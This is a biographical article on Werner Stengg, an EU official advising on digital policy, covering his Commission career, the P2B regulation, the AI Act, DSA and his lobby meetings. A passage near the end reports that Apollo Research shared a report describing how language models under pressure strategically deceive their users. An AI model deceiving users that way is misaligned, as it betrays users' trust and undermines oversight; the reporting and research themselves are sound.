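# Werner Stengg: a career in European Union digital policy

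## Who is Werner Stengg, and what did he do before 2019?

Werner Stengg is an Austrian official who has worked for European Union institutions since 1996. He advises Henna Virkkunen, the member of the European Commission in charge of digital policy. His brief includes the AI Act, the 2024 EU law that regulates artificial intelligence according to the risk it poses. The Commission, the EU's executive, proposes EU laws and enforces some of them. Under the AI Act, it supervises the companies behind general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and form part of many products.

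Werner Stengg advises a European Commissioner, one of the politicians who lead the European Commission. He holds no elected office and is little known outside Brussels, but he matters to AI rules because a Commissioner's portfolio is too wide to master file by file. Commissioners rely on a handful of advisers to read drafts, hear lobbyists and suggest where to hold firm and where to compromise. Before 2019, Stengg was a manager in the departments that write those drafts.

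### Departments and cabinets

The European Commission's permanent departments are called Directorates-General, or DGs. Their officials gather evidence, consult the public and write the first draft of a law. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the 2022 law on how online platforms must handle illegal content and risks to society, began this way. DG CONNECT, the department for digital policy, was the lead department for assessing the law's likely effects and consulted a steering group from other departments, including agriculture, according to the Commission's note on the procedure.

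A cabinet is the personal staff of a single Commissioner. Its members explain to the Commissioner what a draft law would do, carry political instructions back to the department, and bargain with other cabinets when Commissioners disagree. They do not draft laws. If, for example, the digital department proposes a duty on platforms that the Commissioner for trade expects to cause a dispute with the US government, advisers from the two cabinets look for wording that both Commissioners can accept. The advisers settle most disputes this way, and the Commissioners deal with the rest.

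Cabinet members and their Commissioners must also publish information on, and minutes of, all their meetings with interest representatives (lobbyists). The rule appears on Commissioners' official pages, such as the European Commission's *Stéphane Séjourné*, on the French Executive Vice-President for industrial strategy. So once an official joins a cabinet, the public can see which companies and campaign groups he meets.

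### Early career, 1996 to 2006

Stengg comes from Styria, in south-eastern Austria, and holds a doctorate from the Vienna University of Economics and Business Administration. He entered EU service in 1996, the year after Austria joined the Union. Published accounts differ on where in the EU service he started.

Most of the sources on Werner Stengg are short biographies from organisations in the policy world. They include Lexxion's *Werner Stengg*, from a legal publisher in Berlin; Stanford HAI's *Werner Stengg*, from a Californian research institute; and the International Institute of Communications' *Werner Stengg (Dr)*, from a debating forum for regulators and industry. Two Brussels think tanks, Bruegel and CERRE, have each published two versions. Bruegel's *Werner Stengg* dates from his years as a head of unit, and a later page has the same title. CERRE's *Werner Stengg* has a longer and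 a shorter version. Table.Media's *Werner Stengg* (2022), a profile published in November, draws on his own memories.

| Source | Entry into EU service | Early employers named |
|---|---|---|
| Lexxion, Stanford HAI, Bruegel (later version) | "European institutions", 1996 | None |
| International Institute of Communications | "European Commission", 1996 | None |
| Table.Media | First Brussels job at the Council | Council |
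| Bruegel (earlier version) | No date | DG Budget, DG Enterprise |
| CERRE (longer version) | No date | DG Budget, DG Enterprise, Council |
| CERRE (shorter version) | No date | DG Budget, Council |

Stengg very probably began at the Council, where ministers from the member states negotiate EU laws, and moved to the Commission later. The Council is an EU institution like the Commission, so if he started there in 1996, he did join "the European institutions" that year, and most entries in the table are consistent. The exception is the International Institute of Communications entry, which conflicts with Stengg's own recollection and both CERRE texts. Its wording otherwise follows Lexxion's almost line for line, so the difference is more likely an editor's mistake than separate evidence. None of the short biographies gives the year of the move.

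That first job concerned maritime transport. Stengg told Table.Media that people laughed at the idea of someone from a landlocked country dealing with ships. On his missions to London, the other officials were all former captains, and he, "a Styrian and a skier", sat among "sea dogs". He told the story to argue that someone in his trade can learn any subject by reading.

Lexxion lists three kinds of work before 2006: spreading the practice of policy evaluation across the Commission, negotiating textile trade agreements, and negotiating rules for aviation and shipping. Policy evaluation means checking afterwards whether a law or spending programme did what it was meant to do. Shipping comes last in this list but first in Stengg's own account, so the list seems to run backwards in time. He would then have moved from transport to textiles and then to evaluation. The textile agreements were both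 bilateral and multilateral. Until the end of 2004, quotas governed much of the world's trade in clothing, and the EU negotiated them country by country. The biographies don't specify which of these jobs were in DG Budget and which were in DG Enterprise.

### Head of unit, 2006 to 2016

In 2006 Stengg became a head of unit, the manager of a small team inside a Directorate-General, and he held posts of that rank for thirteen years. The first were in DG Internal Market and Services, which was then the department for the EU's single market. According to Bruegel, these covered "better regulation" first, then online and postal services, and public interest services.

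Better regulation is the Commission's name for its own quality control, which means estimating what a law will cost, consulting the public before proposing it, and reviewing it some years later. CERRE also lists economic analysis in this part of his brief. Public interest services are services that governments want everyone to have even where the market would not provide them, such as postal delivery to a mountain village.

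The "online" services in Bruegel's list are presumably online gambling, which Stanford HAI also pairs with postal services. Neither Lexxion nor Bruegel gives the first or last year of this post, but Lexxion places it between 2006 and 2016, and Bruegel lists it after the better-regulation job. The Commission did its main work on online gambling within that period, from 2012 to 2014. It is a fair guess that he handled some of it, but the biographies connect him only with the subject, not with any particular text.

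Gambling was a difficult field for the Commission because each country had its own rules, but online gambling crossed borders. On 23 October 2012, the Commission published a plan, *Towards a comprehensive framework for online gambling*, and a background study, *Online gambling in the Internal Market* (2012). The European Parliament's summary of the plan, *Online gambling in the internal market*, gives an estimate of about 6.84 million Europeans gambling online. The Commission expected yearly revenues to rise from €9.3 billion in 2011 to about €13 billion in 2015.

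The plan had five priorities: bringing national rules into line with EU law, cooperation between regulators, protection of players and minors, action against fraud and money laundering, and action against match-fixing. It left the national systems in place. A country could still refuse entry to a betting firm licensed elsewhere in the EU if it could show that the ban served a real public interest and that its policy was consistent. The Commission had already opened legal cases against several governments on this point, and promised to speed them up. Otherwise it relied mainly on non-binding recommendations. Its recommendation on protecting players, issued in July 2014, set out principles on age checks, spending limits and advertising.

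It did not lead to an EU-wide gambling law. The Commission closed its expert group of national gambling regulators in December 2017 and later rejected a Dutch request to revive it, as iGaming Capital's *European Commission rejects call to reestablish expert group on gambling* reports. Hambach, Fuchs-Raicher and Kirichenko were still looking for a workable way to establish common rules in *Harmonization in EU gambling law* (April 2026).

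### Online platforms, 2016 to 2019

In September 2016, Stengg moved to DG CONNECT as head of the unit "E-Commerce and Online Platforms". According to Lexxion, he was mainly in charge of the E-Commerce Directive, the Geo-blocking Regulation, and a proposed regulation on how platforms treat the businesses that sell through them.

The best-known part of the E-Commerce Directive, which dates from 2000, limits the liability of services that store what their users upload. For example, a marketplace is not liable for a user's listing of counterfeit trainers as long as it does not know about the listing. Under the procedure lawyers call notice-and-action, once the brand owner sends a notice, the marketplace must act quickly or lose this protection.

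A marketplace that searches its own listings for fakes may find some, and then it knows about them. In a public consultation, platforms told the Commission they feared they might lose the exemption by making such voluntary checks. In a text on EU Monitor, the Commission took the concern seriously and called for more clarity, since the law would otherwise discourage the policing that governments were asking for. The DSA later took over the exemption.

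Geo-blocking is the practice of turning customers away, or charging them more, because of where in the EU they live. The Commission proposed a law against it in May 2016, some months before Stengg arrived, and the regulation followed in 2018. The regulation covers three situations, and the European Commission's *Geo-blocking* gives an example of each. In the first, a Belgian finds the best price for a refrigerator on a German website. The shop must sell it to him on the terms a German would get, but it need not deliver to Belgium, so he collects the refrigerator or arranges the transport himself. The other two concern electronic services, such as web hosting, and services at a fixed place, such as a family ticket to a French theme park.

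The regulation therefore required traders to sell to customers abroad, but not to ship to them. It excluded audio-visual services and transport entirely, and parts of it did not apply to e-books, music, games and software. A European Commission review sent to Parliament and Council in July 2024 found that traders blocked fewer customers in the areas the law covers. Parcel prices, tax requirements and differing national rules still kept many people from buying abroad.

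The law most closely tied to Stengg's time in the unit is the 2019 regulation on platform-to-business (P2B) relations. It was the first EU law on the subject, as the Council noted in WiredGov's *Doing business through online platforms* (2018). It addressed small firms' dependence on platforms to reach millions of customers. A platform could change its terms or close a firm's account, and the firm had no effective redress, according to the European Commission's *Platform business trading practices*.

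A potter might make most of her sales through one marketplace. Under the regulation, the marketplace must write its terms in plain language and warn her before changing them. It must also tell her the main factors that decide the order of search results. If it sells its own pots, it may favour them, but it must disclose any advantage it gives them. It can close her shop, but it must usually give her 30 days' notice and a statement of reasons. Unless the marketplace is a small company, she can take the matter to its internal complaints desk.

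Stengg defended that restraint in April 2019, in Lexxion's *Interview with Werner Stengg* (2019). Asked whether the regulation went far enough, he called this "a value judgment" without a right answer. "We deliberately designed it as a light-touch Regulation", he said, because it had to fit more than 7,500 very different platforms. The "we" is the Commission, or at the narrowest his unit, and the remark does not show who had argued for the light touch. He also said the scope was narrow because the Commission's analysis had found an imbalance of bargaining power between platforms and the firms that depend on them. The regulation therefore addressed that imbalance and did not oblige platforms to open their ranking systems to public authorities. He advised companies that they had twelve months from the summer of 2019 to rewrite their terms and, above a certain size, to set up the complaints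 desk. He left the unit for Margrethe Vestager's cabinet before the end of 2019.

The P2B regulation may not survive in the form he described. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed two laws to simplify its digital rules, one on AI and one on data and other matters, and the second would repeal the regulation (Irish Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment, *Provisional agreement reached on the Digital Omnibus on AI*; European Parliament, *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*). The Commission reasoned that most of the regulation had become redundant because of two newer laws, the DSA and the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the 2022 law that limits what the largest platforms may do to rivals and business users.

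Stengg's native Austria disagreed, as did Belgium, Italy and the Netherlands. In their *Non-paper on the repeal of the P2B Regulation in the Digital omnibus*, they pointed out that most platforms are too small for the DMA to cover, and that the DSA's complaints system deals with illegal content and breaches of a platform's terms. If the potter's listings vanished through a technical fault, she would have nowhere to complain. National authorities would also lose their power to step in for local traders. These are good objections, and the last is the hardest to answer, because the Commission enforces the DMA centrally while the DSA mostly leaves a platform to the authorities of its home country.

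Repeal would also create a technical difficulty, because the DMA borrows its definitions of "online intermediation services" and "online search engines" from the P2B regulation. Göhsl (2026) argued in *The EU May Repeal P2B Regulation as Part of Its Digital Omnibus* that repeal would therefore force legislators to reopen the DMA. The point is sound but less urgent than it looks, because the Commission's proposal would keep both definitions in force until the end of 2032, along with the rules on account closures, complaints and national enforcement.

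The governments have since moved towards the four objectors' position. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a compromise draft of 21 May 2026, would trim the regulation rather than repeal it. It would remove only one of the provisions that the four wanted to save, the duty to justify parity clauses, which forbid a trader on a platform to offer better terms elsewhere. By 1 June the Council's chair saw delegations converging on this part of the package, according to the Council of the EU's *Guidance for further work* (2026).

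The Council settled its position on the whole proposal on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Parliament expects to settle its own in February 2027 (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026), and only then can the two sides start negotiating a final text. The AI law in the package has been in force since July, but any part of the data law can still change (KIberblick, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026). The P2B regulation of 2019 remains law until the two sides agree.

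## What was his job in Vestager's cabinet?

Margrethe Vestager, a Danish liberal politician, had been the Commissioner for competition since 2014. When Ursula von der Leyen's first Commission took office on 1 December 2019, Vestager kept that job and also became an Executive Vice-President, a Commissioner who coordinates the work of other Commissioners in a broad field. In this second role, she led the digital programme, "A Europe Fit for the Digital Age". *Das nächste Google sollte aus Europa kommen*, the Technical University of Munich's account of its president's visit to her cabinet, refers to her in this second role.

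Vestager's two jobs gave her different powers. She was in charge of DG Competition, the department that investigates mergers and cartels, but DG CONNECT, where Stengg had run the platforms unit, answered to Thierry Breton, the French Commissioner for the internal market. Vestager could question drafts of digital laws, push for changes and settle disputes between colleagues, but the officials who wrote the drafts worked for Breton.

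Stengg joined Vestager's cabinet in 2019. Biographies such as the European Internet Forum's *Speaker profile* give the year but not the month. He was still speaking as a head of unit in April. He most likely joined in December, because Commissioners form new cabinets when a new Commission starts.

### His files and his colleagues' files

Stengg was a Cabinet Expert, an adviser in charge of specific policy files. The fullest list of those files is on an archived European Commission web page, *Margrethe Vestager's team*. The page is undated, but it mentions the Ukraine Facility, an aid fund the Commission proposed in June 2023, so it describes the last year and a half of her term.

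| Adviser | Digital files on the team page |
|---|---|
| Werner Stengg | AI and data policy, DSA, disinformation, audiovisual media, copyright, e-privacy, digital identity, digital skills, standards |
| Stengg and Liliane Karlinger | Telecoms and connectivity |
| Liliane Karlinger | DMA |
| Hanna Zinner | EU-US and EU-India Trade and Technology Councils, cybersecurity, implementation of digital legislation |
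| Thomas Woolfson | Chips Act, industrial alliances on chips and cloud computing |

The DMA is the most surprising omission from Stengg's list, since it is the sister law of the DSA. Karlinger had it, which made sense because it deals with market power and the rest of her list was mostly antitrust and merger cases. Zinner handled digital relations with other countries, including the council in which EU and US officials discussed technology and trade. Cybersecurity was on both her list and Stengg's, where it appeared next to mobile networks.

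AI was a small part of his official portfolio. One of the fourteen entries covered AI, data policy and "metaverses". AI also appeared under the coordination of the digital programme, alongside connected cars and e-government. He was also the cabinet's contact for Austria. His files changed over the years. Bruegel includes space in his brief, while the team page lists it under two of his colleagues.

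### The AI Act

The AI Act bans a few uses that it ranks as the riskiest, such as social scoring, in which an authority rates people's trustworthiness from their behaviour. Uses in fields such as hiring, education and border control count as high-risk, and the developer must show that the system meets standards before selling it. Schyns (2023), in *The lobbying ghost in the machine*, cites an estimate that 10 to 15 per cent of AI systems would fall into this class. Chatbot developers must make sure users know they are dealing with a machine. The Act adds no duties for spam filters or most other software.

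The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which don't fit this scheme because the same model can draft a birthday poem or rank job applicants. Developers must document how a model works, publish a summary of its training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. Developers of the most powerful models must also test for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) calls the result a hybrid, mostly product-safety law with some protection of fundamental rights added.

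Work on the law began before Stengg joined the cabinet. The Commission announced an AI initiative in April 2018 and set up an expert group two months later. The group delivered ethical guidelines and policy recommendations in 2019. In February 2020, when Vestager had been in her digital role for less than three months, the Commission published a white paper, or discussion document, with five options for regulation. DG CONNECT prepared the paper under Breton. Vestager's cabinet could influence which options it included and how strongly the Commission favoured one.

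The next fourteen months mattered more because DG CONNECT then turned the options into legal articles. Accounts of the Act usually name Gabriele Mazzini, an official there, as its chief architect. Breton's cabinet gave the department political direction, while Vestager's advisers could request rewrites or delay a draft they disliked. Cabinets do much of their bargaining in meetings known in Brussels as "special chefs", and two of Vestager's staff were responsible for coordinating them. The Commission adopted the proposal on 21 April 2021, and Vestager and Breton presented it together.

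It would therefore be wrong to say that Stengg designed the AI Act. The headline of Table.Media's 2022 profile of him, "co-creator of the digital agenda", is easier to defend because his files covered most of the laws in that agenda, whereas an official in DG CONNECT usually worked on one or two. Still, no published source shows which provisions he argued for or changed.

The Act changed considerably after it left the Commission, whose proposal had no rules for general-purpose AI. According to Council minutes that Schyns obtained, the Commission thought a definition unnecessary "as only high-risk use is regulated." On that reasoning, a bank that used a language model to judge loan applicants would have duties, but the model's developer would not. The Council added the concept to its first compromise text in November 2021. In 2022 France, which then chaired the Council, proposed duties for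 developers, and the Commission came to accept including the concept.

At this stage the two cabinets could shape the Commission's comments on others' amendments, but Parliament and the Council decided their own positions. The Council settled its position on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT (Council of the EU, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2024). Parliament had more time to react, and on 14 June 2023 it adopted a text with a new article on "foundation models", its term for large models that developers can adapt to many tasks.

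The trilogues followed, in which Parliament, Council and Commission negotiated the final text. The Commission's official role in them is to mediate, but it also proposed wording of its own. Lobbyists evidently expected it to do more than mediate, since their meetings with the Commission on AI peaked in June and July, according to *Byte by byte* (2023), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels.

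The most contested piece was a "filter" for high-risk systems. In the 2021 proposal, any system in a listed field such as employment counted as high-risk. The filter let a developer exempt its system by deciding that it met one of three conditions and posed no significant risk. A program that only puts CVs into a standard format might be exempt, while one that ranks the candidates should not be. Parliament's lawyers objected that the compromise left developers too much room to classify their own systems, and more than a hundred civil society organisations called it a dangerous loophole. The negotiators still agreed on the filter in principle in late October.

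Corporate Europe Observatory counts this as a victory for the technology companies, which had certainly asked for something like it. But Parliament had already moved in that direction with a clause that let developers notify the authorities that the high-risk rules did not apply to them, so lobbying of the Commission can explain only part of the outcome.

Vestager was absent for most of these talks. In September 2023 she took unpaid leave to run for the presidency of the European Investment Bank, the EU's lending arm, and Věra Jourová, a Czech Vice-President of the Commission, took over the digital brief, including Stengg's work. *2023 09 26 meeting with Google*, a request for documents that Duffy made on behalf of the German campaign group LobbyControl, describes him as a member of Jourová's cabinet on 26 September. His biographies don't list that post, so the description almost certainly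 reflects the temporary arrangement. Any advice he gave on the AI Act that autumn would have gone to Jourová.

The talks also came closest to failing that autumn. France, Germany and Italy reportedly opposed any binding rules for foundation models, and Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting. A coordinating cabinet could help keep the Commission's position consistent in such a dispute, but the three governments had to be persuaded in the Council. Breton, whose department had drafted the Act, spoke for the Commission when the three institutions reached a deal in December, after what Gstrein and colleagues describe as a 36-hour marathon. The deal kept the rules for general-purpose models.

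Only formal steps remained. Parliament approved the Act on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. The Council adopted it on 21 May as an "A" item, without further debate, according to the Council of the EU's *Draft minutes* (2024). The transport, telecommunications and energy ministers adopted it, and preparing the cabinet for their Council was one of the fourteen entries in Stengg's portfolio. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its bans applied from February 2025 and its rules for general-purpose models from August 2025. The high-risk duties were due in August 2026, but amendments that year delayed them by 16 months, according to The Next Web's *Von der Leyen’s AI envoy pick triggers conflict-of-interest backlash*.

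### The DSA, the DMA and the data laws

The Commission proposed the DSA and the DMA together on 15 December 2020. The DSA was closer to Stengg's experience than the AI Act, because it built on the E-Commerce Directive, which his old unit had managed. As with the AI Act, DG CONNECT wrote the draft under Breton, and Vestager's cabinet coordinated.

Christel Schaldemose, a Danish Social Democrat, led Parliament's negotiations on the DSA. In *EU's Perspective on Digital Regulations* (2025), the transcript of an event at CSIS, a Washington think tank, she recalled that the institutions finished in record time because they felt it was urgent. She stressed that the law does not define illegal content. Denying the Holocaust is a crime in Germany but not in Denmark, so a platform that receives a notice about such a post must act on it in Germany but may leave it up in Denmark.

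The largest platforms, those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, must also assess every year whether their services endanger such things as public health or democracy, and reduce the risks they find. Schaldemose gave the example of a girl who searches for healthy food and ends up with a stream of posts about anorexia. The platform has to stop its algorithm from promoting those posts to young people, but it doesn't have to delete them if they are legal.

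She counted about 23 such platforms in February 2025. The Commission supervises them itself, which explains why the entry in Stengg's portfolio reads "regulation and enforcement" and why his work on the DSA could continue after the law was finished.

The DMA sets fixed rules for a few very large companies, which it calls gatekeepers. For example, a gatekeeper that runs an app store must let developers tell their customers about cheaper offers elsewhere. Karlinger was responsible for the DMA by the time of the team page. Penelope Papandropoulos, another of Vestager's advisers, may have been responsible for it earlier. She attended meetings with Stengg and Google about both laws in 2021 and 2022.

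DG CONNECT drafted the two main data laws. The Data Governance Act of 2022 sets conditions for companies that act as go-betweens in data sharing, and for the reuse of sensitive data that public bodies hold. The Data Act of 2023 allows the owner of a connected tractor, for example, to obtain the data it produces and pass them to an independent repair shop. Data policy is on Stengg's list, but in March 2021 his colleague Alejandro Cainzos met a group of large industrial companies about data sharing between businesses. Stengg may have taken on that part of the file later.

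### Meetings with lobbyists

Stengg's meetings with lobbyists are the best-documented part of his job because cabinet members have to publish them. The published analyses do not give a total for him. Commissioners and their cabinets held 15,692 such meetings between 2019 and 2024, 19 percent fewer than under the previous Commission, according to Table.Briefings' *Commission fewer lobby meetings under von der Leyen* (2024).

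*Who has been lobbying the European Commission?* (Kergueno, 2022), an analysis for Transparency International's EU office, lists the three people who hosted the most meetings in the first half of the term, up to July 2022. They were Breton, with 955, an adviser to the Commissioner for jobs, with 502, and that Commissioner himself, with 462. Stengg was not among them, so he had at most 462 meetings in that period. Kergueno counted 14,397 meetings for the Commission's leadership by that date. If Table.Briefings had counted in the same way, its total would leave implausibly few meetings for the rest of the term, so the two totals should not be compared.

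Individual meetings are easier to trace. IEU Monitoring reproduced part of the Commission's register for March 2021. Requests for documents on AsktheEU, a public website, revealed other meetings. *Meetings between Google and the commission regarding the Digital Services Act* (Hol) and *Verstager Google Meeting 2022-10-25* (van Vucht, 2024) concern Google. Vranken (2023) wrote *Meetings on the AI Act* for Corporate Europe Observatory. *Meeting between Werner Stengg and Mistral AI on the AI Act* (Verheecke, 2024) and *Lobby meeting with Apollo* (Eberhardt, 2025) each concern a single meeting.

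| Date | Organisation | Subject | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March 2021 | Google | DSA, DMA, AI | IEU Monitoring |
| 10 March 2021 | Apple | Data portability, DSA | IEU Monitoring |
| 15 March 2021 | German media regulators | DSA | IEU Monitoring |
| 15 March 2021 | Deliveroo | Platform workers, DSA | IEU Monitoring |
| 17 March 2021 | Slack | DSA | IEU Monitoring |
| 10 March 2022 | Google | DSA, DMA | Hol |
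| 25 October 2022 | Google | Not given | van Vucht |
| 2 December 2022 | Google | DSA, DMA, publishers' right | Hol |
| 31 March 2023 | OpenAI | AI Act | Vranken |
| 5 May 2023 | Twilio | AI Act | Vranken |
| 12 May 2023 | Universal Music | AI Act | Vranken |
| 26 September 2023 | Google | Not given | Duffy |
| 1 March 2024 | Mistral AI | AI Act | Verheecke |
| 19 April 2024 | Apollo Research | AI | Eberhardt |

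Five of these fourteen meetings were with Google, and six were about AI. Neither figure is a good guide to his diary as a whole, because most of the people who filed the requests were looking for large technology companies. The five meetings of March 2021 are a better sample, since nobody picked them for their subject. All five dealt with the DSA and only one also dealt with AI, although the Commission was six weeks away from proposing the AI Act.

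By 2023 the balance had probably shifted. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 97 meetings on AI held by senior Commission officials that year: 84 with companies and trade associations, twelve with civil society and one with academics or research institutes. The count covers Commissioners and cabinets across the Commission, and Stengg's share is unknown.

The meeting with OpenAI came at a sensitive moment. In March 2023 Parliament's lead negotiators had proposed treating systems like ChatGPT as high-risk, and lobbyists met members of Parliament about AI 67 times that month, more than in any other month. Stengg accepted OpenAI's request himself, as the title of a released file shows. The Commission left the meeting out of its first reply to Vranken and supplied the minutes after he pointed out the omission. In June, *OpenAI Lobbied E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023), published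 in *Time*, used documents about the company's EU lobbying in general to report that it had worked to weaken the Act while publicly calling for stronger rules.

OpenAI also asked to see Vestager, and the files include papers on a second meeting, on 31 May. A year later, Mistral AI, a French developer of language models, similarly met Stengg on 1 March 2024 and then Vestager in late April. By then the negotiators had settled the text of the AI Act, so Mistral had more to gain from discussing how the Commission would apply it. These are only two cases, but they fit the usual work of a cabinet, in which an adviser meets a company before the Commissioner does.

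Stengg did not handle all of the cabinet's AI meetings. *Meetings* (Gennet, 2024) is a request by two Politico reporters for documents on eight meetings in early 2024, including Vestager's meeting with the chip designer Nvidia and her cabinet's meetings with a software trade group and the German insurers' association. The request does not name the advisers who took part.

The meeting of 19 April 2024 became public partly by accident. Eberhardt, of the German finance watchdog Finanzwende, asked what Stengg and Karlinger had discussed with Apollo Global Management, an American investment company. The Commission replied that members of the cabinet had met Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. Eberhardt asked for the papers anyway, and received the minutes and a technical report that Apollo Research had shared with the cabinet. The report described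 how language models under pressure can strategically deceive their users.

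## What does he argue about digital and AI rules?

In August 2024, while Stengg still worked for Vestager, the academic publisher Edward Elgar published his book *Digital Policy in the EU*, which covers the digital laws of her term and the history behind them. He presents the EU's programme as "human-centred", meaning that it starts from people's rights and expects companies to use technology in a trustworthy, transparent and accountable way. He consulted most of his online sources in December 2023 and January 2024, around the time Parliament and Council reached a deal on the AI Act.

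In the book, Stengg defends his own employer's laws. Bill Echikson of the Center for European Policy Analysis, an American think tank, makes this point in one of five endorsements on the publisher's page, though he also finds Stengg "fair and considered". Another endorsement comes from Bruno Liebhaberg of CERRE, which hosted a debate with Stengg a few weeks after publication. These endorsements are promotional, and no independent review seems to have followed. Jasper van den Boom, a competition researcher, calls the book a great reference work but notes that it has hardly any personal anecdotes. Readers probably won't learn which clauses Stengg fought for.

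### Why the older rules were no longer enough

According to its contents page, *Digital policy in the EU* has an early chapter on four problems with online platforms: network effects and concentration, a lack of transparency and public accountability, the disruption of existing industries, and the "externalisation of societal harms". A later chapter makes "the case for a paradigm shift", beginning with how digital markets fail.

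Economists say a market fails when buyers and sellers each act sensibly but produce a bad result for society as a whole. Network effects are the standard digital example. A messaging app with ten users can connect 45 pairs of people, and one with twenty users can connect 190. A newcomer with a better app may still lose because everyone's friends are on the old one. Externalised harm is another kind of failure. If angry posts keep people scrolling, the platform earns advertising money while the people the posts target suffer the harm.

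Stengg names two more problems, "misalignment of interests" and "opacity". A marketplace starts as a go-between, but once sellers cannot do without it, it can set the terms for both sides and even compete with its own sellers. Sellers often cannot see why their goods have dropped in the search results. CERRE's *Twilight in EU Digital Policy* (2024), a summary of the think tank's debate, describes the same shift from an early internet industry with many small firms and low barriers to entry to today's platforms, which "set the frame for the markets they organise".

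The EU wrote its basic rules for the earlier industry. The E-Commerce Directive of 2000 dealt mainly with what a service did once it knew about a particular illegal item. It does little about a recommendation system that sends a legal but harmful video to millions of teenagers, or a marketplace so large that sellers have to accept its decisions.

In 2019 Stengg defended the P2B regulation as deliberately light-touch. It mostly required platforms to explain their conduct, while the DMA bans some of that conduct outright. By 2024 he was arguing for a paradigm shift. This is the clearest change in his public position over those years, but the Commission made the same change at the same time, so it may reflect the institution's thinking more than his own.

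### Three ways to aim a law

Stengg devotes a chapter to whom new rules should bind, if they are necessary, and gives three answers. The chapter's section titles don't mention particular laws, but it is fairly easy to find one that fits each answer.

| What the law targets | Stengg's title | EU law that fits | Example of a duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A type of service | "You are what you do" | The DSA's basic rules | Any service that stores users' posts must let people report illegal ones |
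| A powerful company | "You are who you are" | The DMA, and the DSA's extra rules for the largest platforms | A gatekeeper must let app developers advertise cheaper offers elsewhere |
| A risky use of technology | "Focusing on risks" | The AI Act's high-risk rules | The developer of a program that ranks job applicants must show that it meets set standards |

Each choice has a drawback. A law that targets a service applies the same rules to a hobbyists' forum and Facebook unless it makes exceptions. One that targets powerful companies avoids this, but it misses small firms that can also do serious damage, and large companies will dispute whether it covers them. Amazon, for example, went to court in 2023 to challenge its inclusion among the DSA's largest platforms. Targeting the use seems fairest, since a bank and a start-up that do the same risky thing have the same duties, but legislators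 must know the uses in advance.

The AI Act's separate rules for general-purpose models do not fit the third approach, because they bind developers regardless of how customers use the model. They are closer to "you are who you are", because they impose heavier duties for the most powerful models.

### Systemic risk and joint rule-making

The longest chapter, at 53 pages, deals with risks to society and democracy. It opens with "systemic risk management", which Stengg presents as a way of "future-proofing" digital law.

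The DSA requires the largest platforms to work out each year how their own services might cause harm, whereas an ordinary rule tells a company what to do. Before an election, for instance, a video platform would have to consider whether its recommendations could spread a false polling date to a million voters. It would then choose a remedy, perhaps showing such videos to fewer people or linking to the official date. Independent auditors check the work, and the Commission can decide that it was not good enough. Because the law describes harms without specifying the technology that causes them, a platform must also consider fake videos from AI tools that did not exist when legislators wrote it.

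*The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act* objects that the law describes risks in vague terms that could cover a huge range of policy issues. These risks include threats to fundamental rights, public security, elections, "civic discourse", public health and the safety of minors. Much then depends on what the Commission chooses to pursue. Companies also write the first assessments of their own services, and they have an incentive to be lenient.

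Co-regulation, or joint rule-making with industry, is meant to fill in some of the detail. Stengg titles this part "Keeping Pace with Technology by Means of Co-Regulation". Companies, often with campaign groups and researchers, draw up a code of conduct, and the law gives it some weight. A code is quicker to revise than an EU law, and the people who know the systems help write it.

The EU's code on disinformation began as a purely voluntary text, and Twitter left it in May 2023. In February 2025 it became the first official code of conduct under the DSA. A platform can still stay out, but it must then deal with the risk in some other way. According to interface, a Berlin technology policy think tank, the Commission may treat adherence to a code as a suitable measure against a risk, but adherence alone does not prove that a platform has obeyed the law. This seems the right balance, because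 if signing were enough, the industry would in effect be writing its own law.

Stengg pairs co-regulation with "crowdsourcing" as a means of monitoring and enforcement. He is presumably referring to the parts of the DSA that rely on outsiders, such as researchers, who may request data from the largest platforms, and "trusted flaggers", expert groups that report illegal content and whose reports platforms must handle first.

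### How much of the book is about AI?

Stengg devoted about ten of the book's 284 pages of main text to AI. Roughly half of them, under the title "Promoting Excellence and Trust in Artificial Intelligence", share their theme with the Commission's 2020 white paper. The rest are about "getting to grips" with general-purpose AI. AI may also come up elsewhere, and almost certainly does in the section on risky uses of technology. Still, Stengg gave far more space to online platforms, the field he had managed in DG CONNECT.

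Stengg's bibliography cites the AI Act as the Commission proposed it in 2021 and as Parliament amended it in June 2023, because the final law appeared only in the summer of 2024. It also lists the voluntary commitments that AI companies gave the White House in 2023, President Biden's executive order on AI and the G7's code of conduct for developers. These were all attempts to deal with advanced models before binding law was ready, so the pages on general-purpose AI probably compare the EU's approach with them.

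No public statement by Stengg from before December 2024 has come to light on severe or catastrophic risks, such as people losing control of an AI system. He certainly knew of the debate. The bibliography includes "An AI Pause Is Humanity's Best Bet For Preventing Extinction", a 2023 essay in *Time* by Barten and Meindertsma, and a *New York Times* report by Roose on industry leaders who had warned of a "risk of extinction", though an author may cite such pieces without agreeing with them. His meeting with Apollo Research in April 2024 dealt with deceptive behaviour in language models, but it is not evidence of what he thought about the subject.

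### Do EU rules hold back innovation?

An old taunt is that Europe regulates because it cannot invent. Stengg's bibliography includes a 2004 example, a *Wall Street Journal* article by Hanrahan and Fry headlined "If You Can't Innovate, Regulate". The serious version of the complaint is that compliance takes money and time. If a law required €200,000 a year in legal and technical work, Google would hardly notice the expense, but a start-up with ten employees would have to give up two or three of them. A law meant to limit the power of large companies can therefore protect them from competitors.

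Overlapping laws make this worse. In November 2024 DIGITALEUROPE (2024), the trade association of the digital industry, complained that the EU had added two data laws on top of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), its main privacy law, and that the complex rules were "causing headaches for business". It asked the EU to implement the AI Act properly and pass no further AI laws. DIGITALEUROPE has an interest in lighter regulation, but Alexandre de Streel, CERRE's academic director, who does not oppose regulation as such, made a related point in the debate with Stengg. He said that legislators will inevitably make mistakes and that the EU must correct them much faster than it did with the GDPR. A start-up may not survive the years a correction takes.

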